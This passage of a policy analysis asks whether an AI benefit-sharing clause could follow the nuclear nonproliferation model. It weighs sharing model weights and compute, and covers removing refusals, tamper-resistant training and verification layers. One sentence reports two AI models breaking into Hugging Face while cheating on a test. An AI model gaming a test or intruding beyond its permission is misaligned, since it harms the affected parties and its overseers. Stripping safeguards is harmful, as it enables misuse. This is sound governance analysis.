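Miller found no clear statistical effect in either direction. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17% a year, against 0.25% for other countries. When he included reactors under construction, the order reversed, to 0.51% against 0.20%. Only one weapons programme began in a country with a working reactor, and only four in the larger group that included reactors under construction. After he allowed for wealth and industry, countries with a power programme had about 40% higher odds of seeking a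 bomb, but the difference could easily be chance. Most of his other models gave a slightly negative estimate. Among countries that pursued a bomb, four of the nine with power programmes got one, as did three of the eight without. Miller acknowledges that the events are rare. His results count against a large effect but cannot exclude a moderate one.

Miller agrees that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks political restraints roughly cancel the advantage. For example, a weapons programme is harder to hide beside a power programme, because the latter involves foreign purchases, conspicuous buildings and usually inspectors. He tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. For countries with power programmes, analysts underestimated progress in 15% of assessments and overestimated it in 48%. For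 the others, they underestimated progress in 52% and overestimated it in 15%. Analysts were therefore less likely to miss progress in countries with power programmes, but not much more accurate overall. The extra suspicion may still deter a government. The United States imposed sanctions on weapons-seekers with power programmes in 29% of the years studied, compared with 9% for those without.

Sanctions also hurt these countries more, because they can interrupt fuel supplies. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. In the 1970s Taiwan had a weapons programme and expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants. At a 1977 meeting about American objections, most officials present said Taiwan had to give way because the United States controlled its fuel. South Korea ended its weapons programme under similar pressure. Both countries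 also relied on the United States for their defence, so fuel was only part of the reason. In Sweden, officials had hoped to obtain plutonium as a by-product of nuclear power. By 1963 they had concluded that reactors running on enriched American fuel made more financial sense, and using that fuel meant accepting inspections.

The threat of sanctions is useful only if suppliers are willing to carry it out. India and Pakistan both used power programmes to justify plants that later made bomb material. The United States sanctioned both in the late 1970s and then waived the sanctions when it had other priorities.

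Miller's main outcome is also too narrow for judging a benefit-sharing clause, because it covers weapons programmes and finished weapons but not latent capability. He cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring a bomb, and 15 of them had power programmes. He considers this imperfect but tolerable, because a country cannot start a nuclear war with a capability it has not turned into weapons.

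### Whether aid leads to bombs or would-be bomb-makers seek aid

A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. If it later builds one, aid and weapons will be correlated in the data even if the aid contributed nothing. Fuhrmann found in his dissertation that states pursuing nuclear weapons were indeed more likely to receive peaceful aid. Suppliers' choices can also produce this correlation. Fuhrmann and Kroenig both found that suppliers favour states with which they share an enemy, and a state with a dangerous enemy may want nuclear weapons whether or not anyone helps it.

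Fuhrmann reports in the dissertation that his main finding held when he accounted for influence in both directions. That is reassuring, but such statistical corrections usually depend on hard-to-check assumptions about why countries receive aid.

Kroenig also compared cases with sensitive aid to the most similar cases without it, matching them on factors such as income, rivalries, alliances and trade. The estimated risk with aid rose to more than thirteen times the risk without it. But researchers can match only on what they can measure, and they have no yearly record of how badly each government wanted a bomb. Kroenig's comparison among countries with active weapons programmes handles this problem better, because all of them wanted a bomb to some degree. The estimated effect there was about half the size of his main estimate, which suggests that some of the apparent effect of aid may come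 from governments' desire for a bomb.

The same doubt applies to Brown and Kaplow's result, since a state planning a weapon would be more interested in a uranium project than a crop-breeding one. In Miller's study, selection could instead have hidden a real danger, because suppliers may have refused reactors to the most worrying states, or the countries that chose nuclear power may have cared less about weapons from the start. Miller found only one country, Libya, where outsiders prevented construction, and it already had a weapons programme. He accepts that he cannot rule out selection.

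Researchers disagree even on which countries have had nuclear weapons programmes. Two lists that Fuhrmann used differ on Libya, Romania, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Because there are so few events to study, a handful of such judgements can change a result. When Miller excluded Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons work began, the strongest evidence in his data for a link between nuclear power and weapons lost most of its statistical support.

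### Which kinds of aid carry the risk

The studies also treat the main Indian and Iranian examples differently.

| Foreign help | Fuhrmann | Kroenig | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS research reactor, India | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Tehran Research Reactor | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Bushehr power reactor, Iran | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| The Khan network's centrifuges, Iran | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

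CIRUS is the clearest case of peaceful aid becoming bomb material, but only Fuhrmann's measure includes it. Kroenig counts India as a country that built a bomb without sensitive aid. Miller excluded research reactors such as CIRUS because he was studying electricity programmes. Neither Kroenig's nor Miller's work is therefore evidence against the worry that CIRUS raises.

The best-supported conclusion is that help with enrichment or reprocessing raises the risk that a country will build a bomb, particularly when skilled people come with the equipment. There is little evidence that a power reactor raises that risk if its owner depends on foreign fuel. The evidence on research reactors and training is weaker. Fuhrmann's finding is plausible, and CIRUS shows how it could happen, but his measure combines these kinds of aid with many others.

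Miller suggests that smaller forms of aid might be riskier than power stations because they attract less attention from foreign intelligence agencies and because the recipient loses less if the supplier withdraws them. Such aid could therefore add to a country's skills without giving anyone much influence over how it uses those skills. If he is right, a benefit that is small and seems harmless is not necessarily safe.

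### The case against the nuclear analogy

Applying these findings to AI assumes that the two technologies are similar enough. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that they are not. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Suppliers could offer nuclear energy to some countries and deny it to others because they controlled plutonium and enriched uranium, which buyers could not easily get elsewhere.

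The essay's central claim is that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But the essay cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. It also predicts that Chinese firms will eventually catch up and that developers will find ways to do more with less hardware.

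The writers also think AI is too widely useful for a nuclear-style bargain. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and many countries do without it, whereas AI has uses in almost every sector. The strategic value of an AI system also depends on how well it performs, whereas a single crude bomb transforms a country's position. The writers would rather rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They acknowledge that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but in June 2025 they called it an ambiguous and unproven concept. Models have become much more capable since then, which makes that exception harder to dismiss.

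Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, draws more lessons from the nuclear record in a 2023 article for Asterisk. Knowledge of how to build a bomb also spread quickly despite secrecy, he writes, and countries of modest means, such as North Korea, managed to build one. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, mainly because most governments judged that the costs outweighed the benefits. Allies' security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm all influenced those decisions. The nonproliferation regime was weak at first and became strong only after about three decades and shocks such as India's 1974 test. On this view, an agreement can limit the spread of a technology even if countries are able to obtain it.

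Robichaud expects computing power to be the main choke point for AI, because outsiders can locate and observe the large clusters of chips that developers use for training. He concedes that it is hard to tell what developers are using a cluster for. His argument is strongest for training new frontier models and weaker for running or fine-tuning existing ones, where the AI Frontiers essay is more convincing.

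If AI has no scarce input, a benefit-sharing clause would add little risk, but suppliers would also have little to offer in exchange for a promise. A clause gives states a reason to join only if it provides something they would otherwise struggle to get, and the nuclear studies are most relevant to such goods.

### Scarce material and copyable files

Nuclear fuel gets used up, as Iran's supply from Argentina did. Suppliers could set conditions again each time a country bought more, and inspectors could weigh the material between purchases.

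A file of model weights, by contrast, does not wear out, so the recipient never needs a new supply. The recipient can also make perfect copies for other people while the supplier still has the original. Miller's account of why Taiwan gave way depends on a supplier that could stop deliveries, so it applies to an AI service that a country must keep buying, but not to weights it already holds. The other restraint he describes, easier detection, also fails for a copy running on a private computer.

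The studies also cover only governments, which have electricity grids and trade to protect. A copied model could reach criminals or terrorists, who are much less exposed to sanctions. Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier for AI. Centrifuge drawings are of limited use to people who have never built a centrifuge, whereas an AI model can help its users install it and fix problems. Libya's difficulties with centrifuges may therefore be a poor guide to how well a country could use a model.

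### Whether AI has a counterpart to "weapons-grade"

Atoms for Peace depended on distinguishing civilian from military technology. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, argues that a similar bargain for AI would be difficult because AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. It adds that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. Robichaud argues that the IAEA can do its job because experts agree on which nuclear activities are risky. He says there was no such agreement about AI when he wrote, and that safety researchers worried about civilian systems as much as military ones.

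The line between civilian and military uranium enrichment is partly arbitrary, since most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done at enrichment levels that also have civilian uses. The categories are still useful because different inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 and get the same answer. An AI agreement also needs a line that different governments can check, even if that line is partly arbitrary.

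Training compute is one candidate, and both Miotti's draft and MIRI's would cap it. Inspectors could in principle count it, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable systems. Someone could also take a model trained under the cap and fine-tune it on dangerous material with little extra compute.

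Hatz and her co-author suggest basing limits on what a system can do. They discuss "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue unless an evaluation finds an agreed "capability trigger". A trigger might be the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Such limits address the danger more directly than limits based on compute, and they would leave most uses of AI unrestricted.

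An AI model's abilities are harder to verify than the fixed composition of a uranium sample, because the result of an evaluation depends partly on how skilfully the testers draw those abilities out. A user with more time may find something the testers missed, and anyone who has the weights can change the model after it passes. Some abilities are also hard to sort into civilian and military grades. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so a supplier could not remove the dangerous part and share the rest.

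An enrichment plant may be a closer nuclear counterpart. Large chip clusters, chipmaking equipment and training expertise can produce dangerous systems, much as centrifuges can produce bomb material, and Kroenig's findings are about that kind of help. Consistent with this comparison, MIRI's draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. But a model can be copied once it has been trained, whereas every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. An agreement that restricts chips, equipment and expertise can therefore still fail if it shares trained models.

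## Sharing model weights

A state that receives a model's weights gets the full result of its training and can run, copy and alter the model without anyone's permission. Weights are therefore harder to control after transfer than anything else a benefit-sharing clause could provide. Developers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining. They have made real progress with hazardous biology but much less with hacking, and a government is better placed than most holders of the weights to remove these safeguards.

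### What the recipient gets

Even a very large model fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Developers typically store each weight in half a byte to two bytes, so the file is 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes. To use the model, the recipient needs suitable chips and some software, most of which is free, but not the training data or the engineers who built it.

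A supplier can ask for the weights back, but it cannot know whether the recipient kept another copy. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no missing material to notice, as they would if uranium were taken from a store. The supplier also cannot measure how much the model is used, because it can run on the recipient's computers without an outside connection. Software that counts and reports requests would not help much, since the recipient can run the same weights with different software. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can send a corrected version, but the recipient can choose not to install it and can keep the old one either way.

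Adam Hadley of the organisation Tech Against Terrorism points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the developer of a hosted model keeps all of these powers. A supplier of weights is in a similar position to Canada after India's 1974 nuclear test, when Canada could end its cooperation but could not stop the reactor. The reactor's location was known, however, whereas copies of weights may be hard to locate.

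### Public release, contracts and sealed facilities

The simplest way to deliver weights is to publish them. A licence may set conditions, but they are often light. Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and larger products must carry its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a ministry or an army could run the model with few obligations. Publication also benefits criminals, and it gives states little reason to sign an agreement because they get the same benefit without joining.

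A supplier could instead give the weights to one government under a contract. The government might promise to limit the number of copies, use them only for stated purposes and leave the safeguards in place. Fewer people would have the weights at first, and the supplier could choose whom to trust. But the supplier would be relying on promises that nobody could check, as Canada did in its agreement with India. Inspectors could visit the computer room named in the contract and still miss a copy in another building. The supplier's main leverage would be the threat to withhold the next model. That threat would matter much less to a government that already has the capability it wanted than to one that wants to stay up to date.

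In a third arrangement, the supplier keeps the weights in a sealed facility in the recipient's country. Local users can query the model but have no access to the weights. The supplier encrypts the weights and holds the keys, and its staff can install updates and read the logs. This is a form of hosted access, but unlike hosting in a distant data centre, it keeps sensitive data in the country and the service can continue if a cable is cut.

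The difficulty with a sealed facility is deciding what happens if the two governments fall out. Requiring the supplier's regular approval to run the machines keeps the recipient dependent, but without that requirement the supplier has no way to switch them off. The host government could also seize the building, and then only the hardware would protect the weights. Some AI chips can work on encrypted files without exposing the decrypted contents to the operator, but researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from comparable hardware, and a government could spend months trying. A sealed facility is therefore much safer than a contract alone, but its safety depends on whether the hardware can withstand a determined state.

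### How easily a holder can remove refusals

The provider of a hosted model can back up the model's training with separate programs that screen requests and answers. A weights file doesn't include these programs, and even if the supplier sends them too, the recipient can leave them switched off. The only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights, which is mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

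Training a model to refuse requests usually leaves its underlying abilities in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around those abilities. Someone who holds the weights can remove the wrapper with further training, without having to teach the model anything new. Some people skip the training and edit refusals out of the weights directly, a practice known as "abliteration".

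In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers report that an additional round of training reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0%. The model is the larger of two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025. It did about as well as before on a test of advanced science, so the training caused little or no loss of ability. Someone who holds a model's weights may not have to do this training, because other people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

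Some models will help with dangerous tasks without any alteration. In the pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark that Hadley describes in *Guardrails Under Test*, almost a third of responses from models with their guardrails in place gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through harmless-looking fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often missed the change. A health ministry that fine-tuned a model on local treatment guidelines could make it less cautious without knowing.

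### What further training can add

Removing a model's refusals gives the holder only the abilities the model already has. Wallace and colleagues also tested how much capability a well-equipped attacker could add. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, using contest problems in which players break into software to find a hidden piece of text.

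The biology scores rose considerably, mostly because the model no longer refused requests and could search the web. It still beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, on only one of the four internal biology tests, by one point. It was also still much worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It usually matched or slightly outperformed the open-weight models already available. The hacking training barely helped. The model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

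OpenAI labels a model "High" if it could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even the altered version of gpt-oss fell below that level, and the company released the original.

The experiment is a good template for testing weights before a transfer, because it measures how dangerous a hostile holder could make them. Its reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss, which passed largely because it was not very capable. The experiment may also have underestimated the risk from that model, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A government with its own weapons scientists could use larger training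 sets and better tools, and could add hazardous documents more thoroughly.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. One test was a simulated break-in to a company, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated company had no active defenders, so a real one might have caught the intruder. However, the testers had not retrained the model to be better at hacking,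 as someone with the weights could.

### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily undo their safeguards. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, teaches a model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up, so that it produces nothing useful. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and found that attackers could consistently defeat such methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. This is a very low barrier, because anyone with the equipment and skill to run several hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands.

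Circuit breaking can fail even without an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the protection quickly wore off. It would therefore be a poor safeguard for weights shared under a benefit-sharing clause, since one of the main reasons to want weights is to adapt them.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is mainly about a different approach, preventing the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one version, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology terms, which took out 8% to 9% of the collection. For another, they used a second program in the last phase of training to restore documents that the list had flagged unnecessarily.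 The filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

The filtered models did markedly worse than an unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions about harmless topics, which specialists use as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. On a harder version of the test that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and reasoning seemed unaffected.

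The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance to this retraining, which the researchers estimate was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can last in weights that someone else controls.

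But 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which O'Brien and colleagues accept is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The biology collection they used, together with related tests, cost its creators more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. These obstacles could well deter a lone extremist, but the sum is trivial for a government, and many governments already employ people who could write the material.

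Search can also supply information the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models questions and gave them summaries of scientific papers that contained the answers, and the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The researchers add that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. This is a fair point about small models that mostly repeat the text they are given, but a stronger model could explain the paper to a novice, compare it with others and suggest what to do when an experiment fails.

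Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. Half of a large dataset is probably still enough to learn from.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

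Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable successor to Kimi K3. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's training exercises. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

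Moonshot then compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. In the company's own test, the model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to use the flaw to run code of its choice. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. With up to three attempts per task, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% and the released model solved 81%. The original Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The released model failed twice as often as the version without the cuts, but an attacker who fails against one target can usually try another.

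The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* has at least two likely causes. First, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Second, the timing differed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional training. The cuts therefore could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. The 81% describes the model as Moonshot released it, but anyone with the weights could train it further on security material, which is plentiful and mostly public.

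Moonshot defended publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek had scored 85.7% on the same test. If so, publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little to what anyone could already download. Moonshot also said that an open model helps people find and fix flaws in neglected software. The argument about marginal risk is reasonable, but publication would still let anyone with the hardware run a model that can exploit most of the flaws it is shown.

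Governments are also having trouble making this distinction. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in the same month China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with restrictions on AI tools for discovering software flaws. A general-purpose model that is good at both doesn't fit neatly into either category, and a clause that excluded "hacking tools" would have the same problem.

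### Theft from the recipient

A government that keeps all its promises can still have the weights stolen. In the nuclear case, Khan was accused of stealing centrifuge plans from Urenco. Theft is a greater risk with weights than it was with those plans, because a stolen copy works immediately, without a decade of engineering.

Every transfer of model weights adds another place they can be stolen from. If, for illustration, each holder had a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one holder and about 33% with twenty. The real figure could easily be higher, because thieves will look for the least secure holder, and one successful theft defeats everyone else's precautions.

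AI is making computers harder to defend. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The case is only indirect evidence about weight theft, but both companies employ security specialists, and a ministry that had just received its first advanced model would probably have fewer.

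A supplier could require machines with no outside connection, a short list of authorised staff and regular security inspections. It could also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file might be traceable to its source. These measures lower the risk, but they cannot recover a stolen file, and they are of little use if the recipient government passes the model to an ally or to its own weapons laboratory. A sealed facility helps more, since fewer people can reach the file. None of these measures matter for weights that are already public, because anyone can download them.

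### When a transfer might be acceptable

The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. Under its proposal, a developer may release the weights of more capable models only after showing that the risks are manageable. A benefit-sharing clause could use similar tiers, possibly based on a model's age, purpose and test results.

A rule based on age is the easiest to administer. A clause could offer any model that is, say, a year old, since similar ones may well be public by then. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI and Google already follow a looser version of this rule. They publish some models but keep their most capable ones hosted, according to Scientific American's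 *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But a fixed delay is a poor substitute for checking what is available, and it doesn't account for how dangerous the model is. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step.

Sharing only narrow-purpose models can offer stronger protection. A model trained from the start to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays has no hacking ability that a holder could bring out. A general-purpose model that the developer has fine-tuned to answer only medical questions still has its other abilities. Some narrow models are themselves hazardous, including ones that could help design more dangerous viruses, so a clause would have to approve each purpose individually.

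There is no good substitute for testing a general-purpose model. Testers would need to remove the model's refusals, retrain it on hazardous subjects and connect it to search, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They should also combine these attacks, because combined attacks defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*, and assume an attacker with a budget closer to a government's than a criminal's. Someone other than the supplier should set the pass mark, because at present one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The model should also have to pass by a wide margin, because methods of drawing out its abilities will improve after the test and the recipient will still have the weights.

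Whether a model passed would depend heavily on how the rule was worded. If Moonshot's figures are right, Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass a rule that allowed any model no better at hacking than those already public, but would fail almost any rule that required the hazard itself to be low.

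## Sharing compute for approved uses

A supplier that shares compute can keep much more control than one that shares model weights, as long as it keeps the machines. It can stop a job, turn away a user and limit how many chips anyone gets, but it cannot easily tell what a job is for. The available checks could in principle reveal a large training run, but they are poor at detecting fine-tuning or misuse of a finished model, both of which can take far less compute.

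### Who can switch the machines off

The simplest arrangement is to sell or give the chips outright. The recipient then decides what the chips run, and nobody else can turn them off unless the maker has built in a lock. The supplier learns how they are used only from inspectors or the recipient's reports. Chips age, unlike model weights, so the supplier can set new conditions when the recipient wants replacements.

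A foreign company can instead own and run a data centre in the recipient's country. Its staff control the accounts and the software, so they can suspend a user within minutes. They can see who booked which chips, how long the chips ran and how much data moved between them, though not necessarily what the data contained. The host government controls the land, the electricity and the police, so either side can shut down the data centre, but only the government could keep it running against the other's wishes.

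A recipient that is given cloud time on machines elsewhere cannot seize the hardware, and the provider can monitor use and cut off access. But a user who trains a model can normally download its weights and keep them after the account is closed. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep the trained model on its own machines too, which would turn shared compute into hosted access.

### Checking a job from vetting to audit

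Suppose a health ministry asks to rent 200 chips for a week to fine-tune a general-purpose model on its treatment guidelines. The provider would start by vetting the ministry. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that an American export rule of November 2026 requires data centres to examine their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. Vetting can expose a front company or a customer with links to a weapons programme, but the provider learns little from it about what an honest customer's staff will do next month, or whether the ministry will lend its account to another department.

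The ministry would then declare the job's starting model, training data, code, number of chips and expected running time. This would give the provider specific claims to check and make any false statement a clear breach of the agreement, though the declaration would not prove anything by itself.

Measurements can set an upper limit on the size of the job. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity, can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that theoretical top speed, 200 of them could do about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in a week, so the provider would know, without looking at the ministry's data, that the ministry had not carried out a training run of 10^24 operations. Power readings would show how hard the chips were working, and network readings would show how much data they exchanged. But fine-tuning a model on virology papers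 would produce much the same readings as fine-tuning it on treatment guidelines.

The same measurements can help classify a job as training or inference (running a finished model). In large training jobs, the chips constantly exchange data to keep the model's weights consistent, whereas inference usually needs less traffic between them. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow network links, so that they can do inference but not large-scale training. Classification would confirm that the ministry was training something, but would not distinguish this from training by a weapons laboratory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard classification as a useful supplement but too coarse to verify compliance alone.

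An auditor can go further by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training on trusted machines and comparing the results with the ministry's records. A close match is good evidence that the declared job took place, although researchers still need better ways to catch records designed to pass the test. The auditor can also test the finished model for dangerous abilities, but may miss some. To rule out a second, undeclared job, the auditor has to account for all the chip time. If the declared work should have taken five days but the chips were busy for seven, the auditor needs an explanation for the other two.

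The deeper checks require access to the data and code, which the ministry may have good reasons to refuse, especially if patient records are involved. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing might help, because it can run an agreed test on encrypted data and release only the result, such as a pass or a fail. But it is more often used to hide a customer's work from the cloud provider, so a clause would have to specify what the provider may still test.

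### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, look for checks that could work even between the United States and China. They break the problem down into four questions:

- Did the declared jobs take place as described?
- Did those jobs follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres run anything else?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

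In this proposal, a "layer" is a set of similar methods that could be used alone to answer all four questions. The proposal has six layers, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to get past the rest.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records what it runs and signs the record | A skilled state may be able to defeat the features |
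| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Devices measure power draw and similar signals, and trusted computers compare them with the declared work | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
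| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's programmes | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

Chip features would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, because every other layer provides only indirect evidence from outside. They start with secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep signed records of the chip's jobs. A stricter version would block forbidden work, or slow the chip down unless it regularly received a new digital licence.

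These features were not ready for an agreement between rivals when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. Nvidia, Huawei and Google had all released or announced chips with some form of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute had used existing versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But individual researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the hardware protections of leading companies, and Baker and colleagues doubted that the next generation of AI chips would be robust either. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips, roughly one year's output in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

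Scher and colleagues, writing in November 2025, cite a 2024 estimate that chip features able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since then, so they counted the two to five years from November 2025, making late 2027 the earliest date. Simpler versions could be usable within months and might be enough for a recipient with little expertise in attacking chips. Where they are not enough, a clause written in 2026 would still need people on site.

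Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can attach them to existing chips. But each side must be sure the devices aren't tools for spying or sabotage, and a thorough system could need millions of them. Small errors also matter. For example, if the system could account for chip time only to within 5%, the unexplained time at a site with 10,000 chips could equal 500 chips running continuously. At realistic speeds, 500 H100s would take about two months to do 10^24 operations.

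The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Baker and colleagues argue that a group that large would struggle to keep a violation secret. This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the engineering, and it was never strong for fine-tuning, which a handful of people can do.

The scheme is meant for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. For example, 3,000 H100s would do roughly 9 × 10^24 operations in three months. Most of the layers could miss much smaller jobs, although chip features and network taps might be precise enough to catch some. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say it is unclear whether an advanced model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

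A supplier that runs the data centre itself chooses the chips, installs its own sensors and employs the technicians, so it does not have to negotiate most of these checks with a rival. A clause that offered cloud time would therefore depend much less on unproven technology than one that required handing over chips.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft shows what a strict regime might look like. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing before it started. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

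The draft also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach each limit.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training) | 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) |
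|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

These times assume that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, because chips in a real training job spend part of their time waiting for data. At that rate, sixteen chips would do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to do 10^24. The calculation also assumes that the chips never stop and that adding more chips speeds up the work in proportion.

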